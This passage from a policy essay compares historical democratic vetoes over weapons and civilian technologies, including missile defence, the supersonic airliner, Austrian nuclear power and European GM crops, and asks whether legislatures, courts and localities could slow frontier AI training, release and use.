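| 6 August 1969 | Allowed research but barred deployment | 49 | 51 |
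| December 1969 | Removed nearly all Safeguard money | 36 | 49 |
| August 1970 | Removed $322.2 million for more sites | 47 | 52 |

Vice President Spiro Agnew voted to break the tie, but his vote wasn't needed because an amendment fails without a majority. Safeguard's money was already in the bill, so the programme's opponents had to win a vote to remove it. They could also have stopped it by defeating the whole bill, but that bill authorised more than $20 billion for the armed forces, and Time put Safeguard's share at $759.1 million, less than 4 per cent. A yearly vote therefore protects a programme inside a large bill much better in practice than the formal default suggests.

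Opponents lost every vote in the table but later got much of what they wanted. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed on 26 May 1972 (Lang 2017, in *SMDC History*), limited each country to two sites, and a later protocol cut this to one. Supporters of Safeguard had argued that building it would give the United States something to trade in such a treaty, so both sides could claim credit. The only American site, in North Dakota, became fully operational on 1 October 1975. The House voted the next day to shut it down, and it closed within months, by which time the system had cost nearly $6 billion.

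### Protests over missile sites

Sentinel, the missile defence system Nixon inherited from Lyndon Johnson, would have placed nuclear-armed interceptors near large cities. In January 1969 more than a thousand people, most of them hostile, attended an Army briefing in Reading, Massachusetts, near one planned site. The defence secretary halted work the following month. In March Nixon renamed the system and moved its first sites to missile bases in North Dakota and Montana.

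Residents had no formal veto over a federal weapons site, but their senators voted on its funding. Protest was probably not the only reason the missile-defence system was moved, since Nixon also wanted it to protect American missiles rather than cities. As with data centres, objectors found it easier to get the project moved than to stop it.

The MX, a nuclear missile with ten warheads, was harder to place. In 1979 Jimmy Carter decided to move 200 of them among 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Utah and Nevada, so that Soviet planners would not know which shelters to hit. Ranchers worried about water and grazing land, and in May 1981 the Mormon church, by far the largest in Utah, came out against the plan. The Air Force also needed Congress's consent to take over so much public land. Ronald Reagan cancelled the shelter plan that October.

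Reagan replaced Carter's plan for mobile MX missiles with a plan for 100 missiles in closely spaced silos in Wyoming. In December 1982 the House voted 245 to 176 to remove the money for producing the first missiles, largely because members doubted that the silos would survive an attack. Congress released production money in 1983, after an expert commission had recommended using existing silos, but in 1985 it limited deployment in those silos to 50 missiles. The Air Force therefore got a quarter of the missiles Carter had planned, without the mobility that had been the main argument for building them.

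Local opposition to the MX missile and Congress's control of its funding reinforced each other. A town that refuses a data centre cannot rely on Congress in the same way, because Congress does not vote on the developer's budget.

### Programmes that stopped early

Congress found it much easier to stop the Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator, or "bunker buster", which George W. Bush's administration wanted for destroying deeply buried targets. The programme was still a study of whether engineers could adapt existing bombs. Congress provided $7.5 million for fiscal 2004, half of what the administration had requested, and none of the $27.6 million requested for 2005. The administration then made a smaller request, but gave up in October 2005.

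The main opponent was David Hobson, an Ohio Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funded nuclear weapons work. Bush's party controlled both chambers, so a member of the governing party blocked the study. Few jobs depended on it, and Hobson could leave the money out of the first draft of the bill. The Senate opponents of Safeguard had the harder task of removing money that a committee had already approved.

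No legislative committee chair can withhold funding from OpenAI's next training run, as one might from a weapons programme. Private investors could refuse to fund it, but they mainly consider expected profits, and voters cannot replace them.

Sweden gave up the option of building nuclear weapons without holding a decisive vote on it. Its supreme commander publicly called for nuclear weapons in 1954, when government scientists were already studying how to make them. The ruling Social Democrats were divided. The party's women's federation opposed the bomb, and a campaign group collected about 95,000 signatures against it. The government refused to fund a weapon design programme in 1958 but paid for research into protection against nuclear attack. The party then agreed to postpone the decision. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

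Postponement satisfied both wings of the party, but it favoured the opponents because building a bomb required new money and a decision to go ahead. Journalists reported in 1985 that some of the protective research had been useful for weapon design, so the restriction was looser than the public had understood. Slocombe includes Sweden among countries where a very small circle made the decision with minimal parliamentary or public input. That may be true of the final choice, but it followed years of open argument. Cost and doubts about its military value also counted against the bomb.

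### Hidden spending

Legislators can use the yearly funding vote as a veto only if they know what they are funding. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had spent about $2 billion by the end of 1945, and officials hid most of it under general headings in the Army's budget. In February 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told three House leaders about the project, and they agreed to get the money approved without explanation. Senate leaders did the same that June. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war production, asked about a huge plant in Washington state but dropped the matter when Stimson asked him to. He received a full briefing only after he became president.

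Civilians were nevertheless in charge. When the project's military commander objected to showing Stimson a report on targets before the Army's chief of staff had approved it, Stimson replied, "This is a question I am settling myself." The United States had little democratic control in 1945, however, and Slocombe, who retells the exchange, warns against equating civilian control with democratic control.

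Britain concealed spending in the same way in peacetime. Chevaline upgraded Britain's Polaris missiles to help them penetrate the defences around Moscow. Edward Heath's Conservative government approved it in principle, and Labour funded it in 1974 at an estimated £240 million, according to a minister's answer in Parliament's official record (Hansard, 1982). Parliament heard nothing until 24 January 1980, when the defence secretary, Francis Pym, announced that it would cost about £1,000 million. A week later he refused to give yearly figures because they would reveal the timetable (Hansard, 1980).

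MPs had in a sense approved the money, since it came from one of the large totals they voted for defence each year. But when a peer asked in 1982 which heading had covered the programme before it was announced, the minister did not say. Retail prices rose about 2.4 times between 1974 and 1980, so inflation would have raised £240 million to at most £580 million. The rest of the increase was an overrun that Parliament might have questioned if it had known about the project.

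The government would probably have won an open vote, because most Conservatives favoured the upgrade. But the vote would have split Labour, whose October 1974 manifesto promised not to move towards a new generation of strategic nuclear weapons. Secrecy therefore spared ministers a fight with their own party as well as keeping information from Moscow.

Scrutiny has improved since then, but slowly. By 1987 the Ministry of Defence had agreed to tell the National Audit Office about its most secret large projects, but not the MPs on the Public Accounts Committee, whom the office assists (Hansard (1990)). In 2024 that committee asked for a new select committee to examine spending on such projects. The Public Accounts Committee later said, in its report on the 2024–25 accounts, that Parliament still knew too little about a nuclear budget of £10.9 billion, 18 per cent of all defence spending (UK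 Defence Journal, *MPs press for scrutiny of rising nuclear spending*). The ministry published no annual update on its nuclear upgrades for 2023 or 2024, according to *The Compelling Case for Scrutiny of DNE* (2026), a brief by the campaign group British Pugwash.

Frontier developers also keep secrets, and they don't have to show legislators a budget. But an employee who discloses a danger at an AI company usually risks being fired or sued, while someone who discloses a classified weapons programme risks prison. California's SB 53 also protects some AI employees who report serious risks. The lighter penalties and legal protection make a lasting secret on the scale of Chevaline less likely in a private company, though an unreleased model can still do harm before anyone reports it.

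### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

After the war, Congress replaced improvised secrecy with the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The act put nuclear development under a commission of five civilians, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The commission owned all material that could fuel a bomb and nearly all the plants that made it. Companies could work on nuclear energy only as government contractors until a new act in 1954 allowed private reactors.

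The 1946 act also created a category called restricted data, which covered almost all information about making nuclear weapons and bomb material. Most government secrets have to be classified by an official, but restricted data is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out. In 1979 the government used the rule to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, which its author had pieced together from public sources and interviews. A judge blocked publication for six months. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

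The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives to oversee the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee could send bills to the floor of both chambers. It thus had the expertise, access to secrets and sole charge of its subject that supporters of a new AI committee want. It generally used them to urge the commission to expand production, and its chairman, Brien McMahon, lobbied Truman to build the hydrogen bomb. Legislators who chose to specialise in nuclear energy tended to believe in it, and those outside the committee knew too little to argue. Congress abolished the committee in 1977 and divided its powers.

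A similar committee on AI need not turn out the same way, because its members could learn from company critics and independent researchers without security clearances. But that advantage would shrink if Congress adopted a version of restricted data for frontier models.

### Dahl's argument

Robert Dahl, a Yale political scientist, thought nuclear weapons had escaped democratic control altogether. In 1953 he wrote that secrecy had put decisions affecting enormous numbers of people in a few hands (Arms Control Wonk, *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb*, 2016). He developed the argument in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), which compared democracy with guardianship, Plato's idea that a wise and virtuous minority should rule.

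Citizens in any democracy delegate decisions to experts. Dahl argued that they can do so safely only if they understand the terms on which they hand over authority and are able to take it back. Otherwise they have given their authority away, and the country can keep holding elections while living under what he called "a de facto regime of guardianship" (quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus, *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy*).

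Dahl did not think the guardians, the experts entrusted with nuclear policy, deserved their power. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture adapted from his book, Dahl (1985) argues that nuclear policy depends on moral questions, such as which targets are permissible, and that weapons experts have no special skill in answering them. The experts also make technical mistakes that outsiders foresee. When American planners put several warheads on each missile, critics warned that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and the Pentagon later suggested that both sides return to single warheads.

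In one of Dahl's examples, one strategy carries a 10 per cent chance of a war that kills everyone in the country, and another carries a 40 per cent chance of a war that kills a quarter of the population. Expected deaths are the same, a tenth of the population. Someone who cares most about national survival will prefer the second strategy, and someone who cares most about avoiding any war will prefer the first. Experts cannot say which choice is correct, even if they can estimate the probabilities, which Dahl doubted. A regulator deciding how much risk to accept from a frontier model would face the same problem.

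Slocombe's paper replies that presidents and defence secretaries answer to voters, and that Congress shares control of programmes and budgets. According to the paper, Congress examined major nuclear systems in more detail than conventional ones of similar cost. A review by the former arms control official Paul Warnke reports the political scientist Bruce Russett's argument that the public knows enough to answer the main questions of security policy (Warnke, in *Controlling the Sword*). The Safeguard debate supports both arguments. Scientists disagreed in public and published books on both sides, so senators could weigh the case without the expertise to design a radar.

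But that debate was about buying a weapon. Slocombe himself accepts that no country has acquired nuclear weapons after a meaningful public debate. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, van Buuren adds that approving a defence budget means agreeing to keep an arsenal, not to any particular use of it. She also finds that governments choose much of the loss of control. They keep their plans secret and let one leader order a strike because they believe deterrence requires it, and different assumptions would allow more people to take part. Other limits on control are inherent, since nobody can reverse a launch and the foreigners it would kill have no vote.

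Dahl was too pessimistic about which weapons a democracy buys, but largely right about how leaders would use them. His distinction between delegating authority and giving it away applies even more strongly to frontier AI, because the officials who ran nuclear policy at least worked for an elected president, while AI executives make comparable judgements about risk without any authority delegated by the public. But most of what these executives know is not a state secret, and legislatures could require them to disclose it.

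### Military purchases of commercial models

A military that buys access to a commercial model mixes the two systems. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Congress ended the bunker buster by refusing to fund it. It can also refuse to fund agreements like these, but a commercial model would then lose only one customer. For a company with $20 billion in yearly sales, a $200 million contract spent in a single year is 1 per cent of revenue.

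Legislatures can use appropriations to block military use of AI, but not its development. Blocking a particular use is also hard, because software subscriptions can be paid for from general computing or operations budgets, where legislators may not notice them. Even fewer legislators will know about a use that is classified. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a European government could avoid some civilian rules by commissioning a separate military version.

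Commercial AI developers can refuse a government's terms more easily than most arms makers, which depend on the government for much of their income. Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, but the government retaliated and the company spent months in court. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving researchers and affected communities a similar power, through committees that could block the transfer of research to a military when they find a credible risk of abuse. The proposal includes appeals and protection against retaliation. The paper's mathematical model assumes that a veto is fully enforced, so it does not test the idea. Such committees could protect people whom elected governments ignore, but voters could not remove the members. The committees would also do little to restrain a developer whose staff and owners want a military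 contract.

Competitors can sometimes delay a purchase too. A company that loses a federal contract can complain to the Government Accountability Office, which usually suspends the contract for up to 100 days. But the Pentagon's 2025 agreement with OpenAI used a flexible form of contract that the office generally does not review.

### A government takeover

A government takeover of frontier AI developers would make their work much more like the Manhattan Project, but a president could not lawfully order one without Congress. In 1952 Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he needed authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes, so Congress would have to both authorise the takeover and appropriate money to compensate the owners.

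In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would start with a pilot project, grow as results justified more investment, and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects into highly secure facilities. He argues that this could be safer and more legitimate than development by large technology companies or a single state.

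The table compares a military purchase with a full American takeover, in which federal employees train models on federal land.

| Veto point | Military purchase | Full takeover |
|---|---|---|
| New law from Congress | Not needed | Added at the start |
| Yearly vote of money | Added for military use | Added for development |
| Developer's right to refuse | Kept, under pressure | Removed |
| Complaints by losing bidders | Added for some contracts | Added for some suppliers |
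| City and county zoning | Unchanged | Removed |
| State pollution permits | Unchanged | Mostly kept, but the president can grant exemptions |
| State frontier AI laws | Unchanged for the commercial model | Removed |
| Copyright injunctions | Removed for copying done for the government with its consent | Removed; owners can only claim money |

A takeover would thus replace many scattered veto points with a few in Washington. It would also reverse the effect of deadlock, because the project would run out of money if Congress failed to act. But frontier AI development would then return to private companies unless the law also barred them from training such models, as the 1946 act barred private production of bomb material.

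Officials could not hide the project's spending the way they did in the 1940s. Belfield cites an estimate that the largest training run possible in 2030 would need about 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. Congress would know the project existed, but it might not know what the models could do or who was using them.

In a partnership where companies kept paying for most of the work, the project could continue without a yearly vote in Congress, while the government's security rules hid its models from courts, states and the public. Congress could prevent this by requiring the project to spend only appropriated money and by giving more than one committee access to its secrets.

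## Comparison with controls on general-purpose and other civilian technologies

The state is usually the only domestic customer for a weapons programme, while civilian technologies have many customers. General-purpose technologies have the most because they are used across most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions.

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the idea of a general-purpose technology in 1995, and Jovanovic and Rousseau restate it as three tests: the technology should spread to most sectors, get better and cheaper over time, and make it easier to invent new products and processes. The US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the internet as examples.

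Frontier AI easily meets the test of improvement, but the other two are harder to judge this early. People already use the models in programming, law and medicine, but industries can take decades to reorganise around a new technology. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, yet electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. By 1919 they supplied more than half.

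The label "general-purpose technology" also fits AI as a whole better than it fits any one model. A frontier model is more like a power station, a large and expensive installation whose output has thousands of uses. Governments have long required companies to get permission to build a power station, while letting anyone plug in an electrical appliance that meets safety standards.

### Rules for each use

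Legislators and regulators in democracies mostly waited until people were using electricity, computing and the internet, and then wrote rules for particular uses. No democracy voted on whether to have these technologies. American insurers and engineers agreed on a national wiring code in 1897, after years of electrical fires. In 1973 Sweden began requiring a permit for computer files about people, but anyone could still buy a computer. This approach suited technologies whose dangers varied widely from one use to another.

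Physical networks were different, because companies had to dig up streets, cross private land or use scarce radio frequencies. An act of 1882 let British local authorities buy out private electricity companies after 21 years, at a price that ignored future profits. This condition on the network deterred investors and slowed the spread of a general-purpose technology, although nobody was trying to stop it. In 1888 Parliament extended the period to 42 years.

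### Britain's railways

Britain's early railways faced the clearest veto at construction. A railway company needed an Act of Parliament to buy land from unwilling owners, so each main line had its own bill, and opponents could send lawyers to argue against it in committee. The first bill for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway failed in 1825, after lawyers for landowners and canal companies exposed errors in the survey. A second bill passed in 1826, after the promoters changed the route to avoid some of the estates and sold a fifth of the shares to the Marquess of Stafford, who had a large interest in a rival canal. The line opened in 1830.

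This veto changed routes and made railways more expensive, but it did not limit their number. In 1846 Parliament passed more than 260 railway acts, covering about 9,500 miles of line. Companies never built about a third of these lines, mostly because they ran out of money. Parliament considered each line separately, and many members held railway shares. A government board set up in 1844 to compare rival schemes lasted about a year, because ministers would not insist on its advice.

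The parliamentary committees that approved railways mainly considered land, money and competition. Safety rules came later and were made separately. Government inspectors started work in 1840, but Parliament made modern signalling and brakes compulsory for passenger trains only in 1889, after a crash at Armagh killed about 80 people. The planning boards that decide on data centres have a similarly narrow remit. The history of the railways suggests that an industry can grow very rapidly, with weak control of its main danger, even when construction requires consent.

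### Nuclear power in four countries

Democracies have restrained some narrower technologies much more than general-purpose ones, and nuclear power is the best-studied case. In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, Kitschelt (1986) compared anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. The movements had similar aims and faced similar alliances of industry and officials, so he looked to political institutions to explain their differences.

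He used two variables. One was how open a political system is to new demands, which depends on such things as the number of parties and the independence of the legislature. The other was the state's capacity to carry out the policies it chooses. This capacity is greater when government is centralised, controls much of the relevant industry and rarely loses in court. The table adds his figures for the average delay, by 1984, to plants originally due for completion between 1976 and 1980.

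| Country | Openness to demands | Capacity to carry out policy | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open | Strong | 26 months |
| United States | Open | Weak | 86 months |
| France | Closed | Strong | 16 months |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | 56 months |

Openness mostly affected tactics. Swedish and American opponents worked through parties, hearings and lawsuits, while the French turned more to confrontation and West Germans combined street protest with litigation. Capacity affected the results more. Delays averaged 71 months in the two weak states, the United States and West Germany, and 21 months in the two strong ones, Sweden and France. Sweden was open enough to reconsider its energy policy and strong enough to carry out a new one. France kept its existing policy, and the United States and West Germany reached a stalemate.

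Opponents of nuclear power rarely won outright in court. Kitschelt found no case in the United States or West Germany in which an appeals court had permanently revoked a nuclear licence. But delay was expensive. A utility that had borrowed $1 billion at 10 per cent interest would owe $1.14 billion after 16 months and about $2 billion after 86. American utilities ordered 231 nuclear plants up to 1974 and only 15 afterwards, and cancelled 134 units between 1970 and 1989.

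Protest does not explain all of this. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and regulators required costly changes after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, notes that some scholars doubt that the movements caused the cuts at all. He also criticises earlier research for focusing on the same four countries, which had strong movements, and for leaving out public opinion and divisions among politicians. His own comparison of 18 countries found that both mattered, along with institutions and how achievable the movement's goal was. He expected opponents to do better in countries such as Denmark and Ireland, where they only had to prevent a nuclear programme from starting. By that reasoning, opponents of frontier AI have the harder task, since companies have already built the industry.

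Kitschelt's framework fits American data centres well, because courts, states and towns can all delay them. It fits training less well, because a government with weak capacity struggles to get reactors built, but a private developer needs little government help to train a model. Weak capacity could even help the developer, since the same courts and states could obstruct a government trying to enforce a halt.

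### Austria's finished power station

Austria went further than any of Kitschelt's four countries. By 1978 it had a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, that needed only permission to start. According to *1974–1978*, an account by hdgö, the country's museum of contemporary history, Chancellor Bruno Kreisky wanted some opposition members of parliament to vote for starting it. When he could not get their votes, he called a referendum and hinted that he might resign if he lost. This gave opposition voters a reason to vote no even if they had nothing against nuclear power.

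On 5 November 1978, 1,606,308 people voted against opening the Zwentendorf nuclear plant and 1,576,839 voted in favour, according to NPP Zwentendorf's *The Year 1978*. The plant could have opened if 14,735 of the no voters had voted yes. Parliament banned nuclear power generation that December, and later governments that wanted to reconsider the ban never found a way. Kreisky stayed in office and won the next election. NPP Zwentendorf's *After the Referendum* puts the total cost at 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion, including maintenance until the owners gave up in 1985.

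Austria's ban on nuclear power has lasted for 48 years. The country could do without nuclear power because it had plenty of hydropower, could import electricity and built a coal plant. Other countries kept developing it, and some of the electricity Austria imports comes from its neighbours' reactors.

### The American supersonic airliner

In 1963 John F. Kennedy committed the US government to developing a supersonic airliner. Britain and France were already working on Concorde, and officials feared losing the market. *The Supersonic Transport*, a case history of the project, reports that Kennedy said technical failure, poor economics or too much public disturbance from sonic booms might justify stopping it.

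All three materialised. Boeing had to abandon its original swing-wing design because the wings were too heavy, and the aircraft's planned weight more than doubled. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) subjected Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for five months. More than 15,000 people complained, although 73 per cent of residents polled thought they could learn to live with the noise. The planned airliner would have been louder. Two reviews that Richard Nixon commissioned in 1969 were damning, and one panel concluded that the foreign threat was not emerging. Nixon kept the reports confidential and went ahead with the project.

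Opponents had organised by then. William Shurcliff, a physicist in Massachusetts, had started the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 and ran it from home in the evenings. He sent newspapers maps of the areas that would hear the booms. The league grew to about 4,000 members and provided most of the money for the American campaign.

In December 1970 the Senate voted to cut off funding for the supersonic airliner. A compromise with the House kept the project going only until the end of March 1971 and provided for a separate vote before then. The separate vote left the project's supporters in a weaker position than the Pentagon had been in over the Safeguard missile defence system, which was one item in a huge bill. The House voted 215 to 204 against the airliner, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST*. On 24 March the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring the money,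 according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 23*. The government had spent $864 million on the project, according to The University Daily Kansan's *SST Funds Severed; Nixon Denounces Move* (1971).

Supporters tried again in May, when the House voted 201 to 195 to revive the project, but the Senate removed the $85.3 million in funding by 58 to 37, according to Voteview's roll-call records. The administration had suggested finding private capital, but no investors rescued the project. Even the manufacturers could make only a marginal case that the plane would compete with ordinary jets.

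Congress had stopped only the American supersonic airliner programme, and both Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144 flew. Restrictions on use then did more damage to supersonic airliners in general. In 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over the United States, which closed most domestic routes to Concorde. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and the last retired in 2003.

FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) proposes replacing the ban on supersonic flight over land with a limit of 0.11 pounds per square foot on the boom that reaches the ground. The airliner Congress cancelled would have produced about 2 pounds per square foot while cruising. The proposal was still pending in late August, according to DLA Piper (2026). The FAA explains that it banned the speed in 1973 because researchers could not identify an acceptable boom. Thresholds based on computing power similarly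 restrict something regulators can measure because they can't yet measure the danger.

### Recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts

Recombinant DNA research combines genetic material from different organisms. Biologists worried about its safety before most politicians had heard of it, and in 1974 some biologists called for a pause in the riskiest experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines that bound only the researchers it funded.

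Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for experiments of moderate risk. The mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings, and on 7 July 1976 the city council asked for a three-month moratorium on experiments at that level of risk or above. The council later extended the moratorium, while less risky work continued.

A board of residents who did not work in the field spent months questioning scientists on both sides. It recommended letting the research proceed with some precautions beyond the federal ones. The council agreed in February 1977, ending the moratorium after seven months, and applied the rules to all researchers in the city, however they were funded. The biotechnology company Biogen later chose Cambridge for a laboratory, and the city is now one of the industry's main centres.

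The pause gave the council time to decide, and it decided in the researchers' favour. The moratorium's short duration also mattered, because the council had to act to keep it in place, whereas in Austria parliament would have had to act to open the plant. But the residents might well have approved the research anyway, because the scientists could show them specific ways to contain an accident.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

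European law required approval before anyone could sell a new genetically modified crop. The EU approved some in 1998, then none for several years. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would hold up new approvals until there were rules on labelling and tracing the crops. The five had enough votes to prevent approval in the Council. The law allowed the Commission to approve a crop itself when the Council deadlocked, but the Commission did not want to override so many governments.

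The EU's halt on approving genetically modified crops took effect without a statute, because crops could not be sold until they were approved. It ended in May 2004, when the Commission approved imports of a modified sweetcorn after the Council again failed to agree. By then the EU had its labelling rules in place, and the United States, Canada and Argentina had brought a case at the World Trade Organization, which later ruled that the delays had broken trade law.

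European farmers still grow almost no modified crops, apart from one maize that the EU approved before the halt. Elsewhere, the area planted with them grew from about 28 million hectares in 1998 to 81 million in 2004. European livestock farmers import large quantities of modified soya for feed, and European shoppers noticed little change. Development moved abroad. In 2012, for example, the German company BASF transferred the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina.

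### Conditions that recur

| Case | Veto used | How long it lasted | What happened to development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in Austria | Referendum, then a statutory ban | Since 1978 | Stopped there; continued in other countries |
| US supersonic airliner | Refusal of public money | Permanent for that project | Stopped there; continued in Europe and the Soviet Union for some years |
| Recombinant DNA in Cambridge | City moratorium | Seven months | Resumed under stricter rules |
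| Modified crops in the EU | Withheld approvals | 1998 to 2004 | Moved abroad; European farming barely resumed |

Four conditions recur, though no case depended on all of them. The activity usually took place at a few visible sites, such as a power station or a university laboratory. The state often paid for it. Where it did not, a licence requirement could have the same effect, because either way the activity stopped if officials did nothing. Finally, people had substitutes, such as slower jets for airline passengers and ordinary seed for farmers.

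Poor commercial prospects probably helped as much as any of these. Utilities cancelled reactors they no longer expected to need, and Concorde never earned back its development costs. Opponents of an unprofitable technology can easily overestimate how much they contributed to its defeat.

### Attempts that failed

These cases could mislead, because people remember the technologies that democracies restrained and forget the failed attempts. A fairer test includes the failures, several of which are closely comparable to frontier AI.

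French nuclear power met most of the conditions. It had about 20 sites, a state-owned utility, a licensing system and large protests against it, yet France cancelled only two plants. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy* concludes from a wider comparison that neither hostile public opinion nor large protests are enough to change nuclear policy. *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*, published in Resources, attributes the difference to the fact that opponents in Germany, Switzerland and Sweden could delay construction through official channels. France also had little coal or gas of its own, so nuclear power was harder to replace.

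Concorde is almost a controlled comparison with the American supersonic airliner. It also had public funding and vocal opponents, and Shurcliff's league supplied about a third of the funds for the British campaign against it. Harold Wilson's government wanted to cancel Concorde in 1964, but Britain had promised to keep funding it in a treaty with France that had no exit clause, and ministers feared a large claim for damages. Congress had made no such commitment to another country and could end the American project by leaving its funding out of a bill.

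In 2001 George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Private donors funded some of the excluded work, and in 2004 California voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research. The restriction slowed some laboratories, but withholding public money cannot stop research that others will fund.

The US government had even less success with encryption. It classed strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad. His supporters later exported the source code legally as a printed book, which volunteers overseas scanned back into computers. Officials relaxed the controls in 2000. The licence requirement failed because people could copy the software without a dedicated site, much money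 or further help from its author.

### Training, release and use of frontier AI

The stages of frontier AI differ in how well they meet the four conditions.

| Condition | Training | Release | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few visible sites | Mostly, for the largest runs | For an online service; not for published weights | No |
| Public money | Very little | Very little | Only where a government is the customer |
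| Licence requirement | Only for the site | No | In some sectors |
| Substitutes | Existing models | Older or rival models | Often the previous way of doing the work |

Training is the stage of AI development most like nuclear power, because it needs large buildings and a great deal of electricity. However, no one can tell from outside whether the chips in a building are training a new model or serving customers. Congress ended the supersonic airliner by withdrawing public funding, but training has no comparable funding to withdraw, and private investors have been far keener on AI than they were on that aircraft. A legislature could still require a licence for training.

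Unlike closing a power station, halting training would also take little away from the public at first, since people could keep using the models they already have. But politicians who fear that China will build a stronger model don't consider last year's American one an adequate substitute. The case for the supersonic airliner weakened when Nixon's advisers played down the foreign threat. An American president would find it much harder to play down the foreign threat in AI, because the Chinese competition is real.

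Whether a licence could control a model's release depends on the form of release. A licence would be enforceable for a model that the company runs online. Published weights are more like PGP, because a licence could deter a company from publishing them but would be of little use afterwards.

Use meets the fewest conditions, and it is where AI most resembles electricity. Regulators can keep a model out of hospitals or courtrooms, often with little disruption because people can go on working as before. Such a rule can protect patients and defendants, but it does little to restrain the developer. The ban on supersonic flight over land hurt Concorde so badly because Concorde had no use other than carrying passengers quickly. By contrast, if an AI developer earned 5 per cent of its revenue from each of twenty sectors, losing three of them would cut its revenue by 15 per cent, and it could still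 train the next model for the other seventeen.

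## Whether these constraints act in time and can be bypassed

The argument that domestic institutions can slow frontier AI has four premises.

1. Institutions can withhold something that developers need.
2. Developers cannot get it elsewhere or manage without it.
3. The refusal comes early enough to affect the models people are worried about.
4. The executive does not override it.

All four conditions have to hold for the same constraint. A town that refuses a data centre has not slowed AI if the company builds it in the next county. A strict national law has not slowed AI either if it takes effect after the models it was written for are already in use.

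### What institutions can withhold

Koonin (2026) argues in *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper, that governments have little to withhold from AI developers. Companies sell the chips openly and researchers have published the main methods, so a determined actor needs only "a credit card and a cloud account". In Koonin's view, AI training is also harder to detect than uranium enrichment, because a data centre training a language model looks from outside like one forecasting the weather.

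That may be true of small models, but a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), and relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. A cloud company knows which customer is renting 100,000 chips, and a legislature can require the company to report that customer.

Koonin mostly asks whether one country can restrain AI development worldwide, which it can't do by refusing consent at home. Within the United States, though, he recommends requiring companies to keep records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents for a government body to inspect.

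A regulator's power to refuse is less useful if it can't judge what it is refusing. Britain gave its AI Security Institute £100 million for its first two years. Chatham House, a London foreign policy institute, says the major AI companies spend more than that in a week. A regulator doesn't need to match their budgets, because testing a model costs far less than building one, but it still has to compete with those companies for staff.

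### Relocation, existing capacity and efficiency

Koonin writes that an AI company that found supervision intolerable "could relocate, distribute, or open-source", but he names none that has done so. Publishing a model's weights would put them beyond a regulator's reach, but the developer would be giving away a product it hoped to sell.

American developers build data centres abroad. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt Stargate cluster in Abu Dhabi, which at full size would be slightly larger than Colossus 2 in Memphis. Two months later they announced a 230-megawatt site in northern Norway. These plans show that developers can find land, power and investors in other countries, but they aren't evidence that refusals at home drove developers away, because OpenAI announced them before most American restrictions on data centres existed.

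Building abroad is mainly a way to avoid needing siting consent from county boards and state utility commissions. The federal government still has some control over the Abu Dhabi site because its chips need American export licences, which the Commerce Department can refuse. An American company also remains subject to American law wherever its chips are, and a state can regulate a model offered to its residents even if the developer trained it in Norway.

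A developer that can't get a new site can also do more training at its existing ones. Suppose it uses 40 per cent of its chips for training and 60 per cent to serve customers. Moving a third of the chips that serve customers to training would increase its training capacity by half. But it would then have less to sell, and it could not repeat the move many times.

Efficiency gains are the hardest substitute to block. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the bottom of that range, a developer that got no new chips for a year could train a model that would have taken three times as many chips a year earlier. Researchers need chips for the experiments that lead to these gains, so a long shortage would probably slow the gains too, but nobody knows by how much.

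### How far models could advance before a law starts

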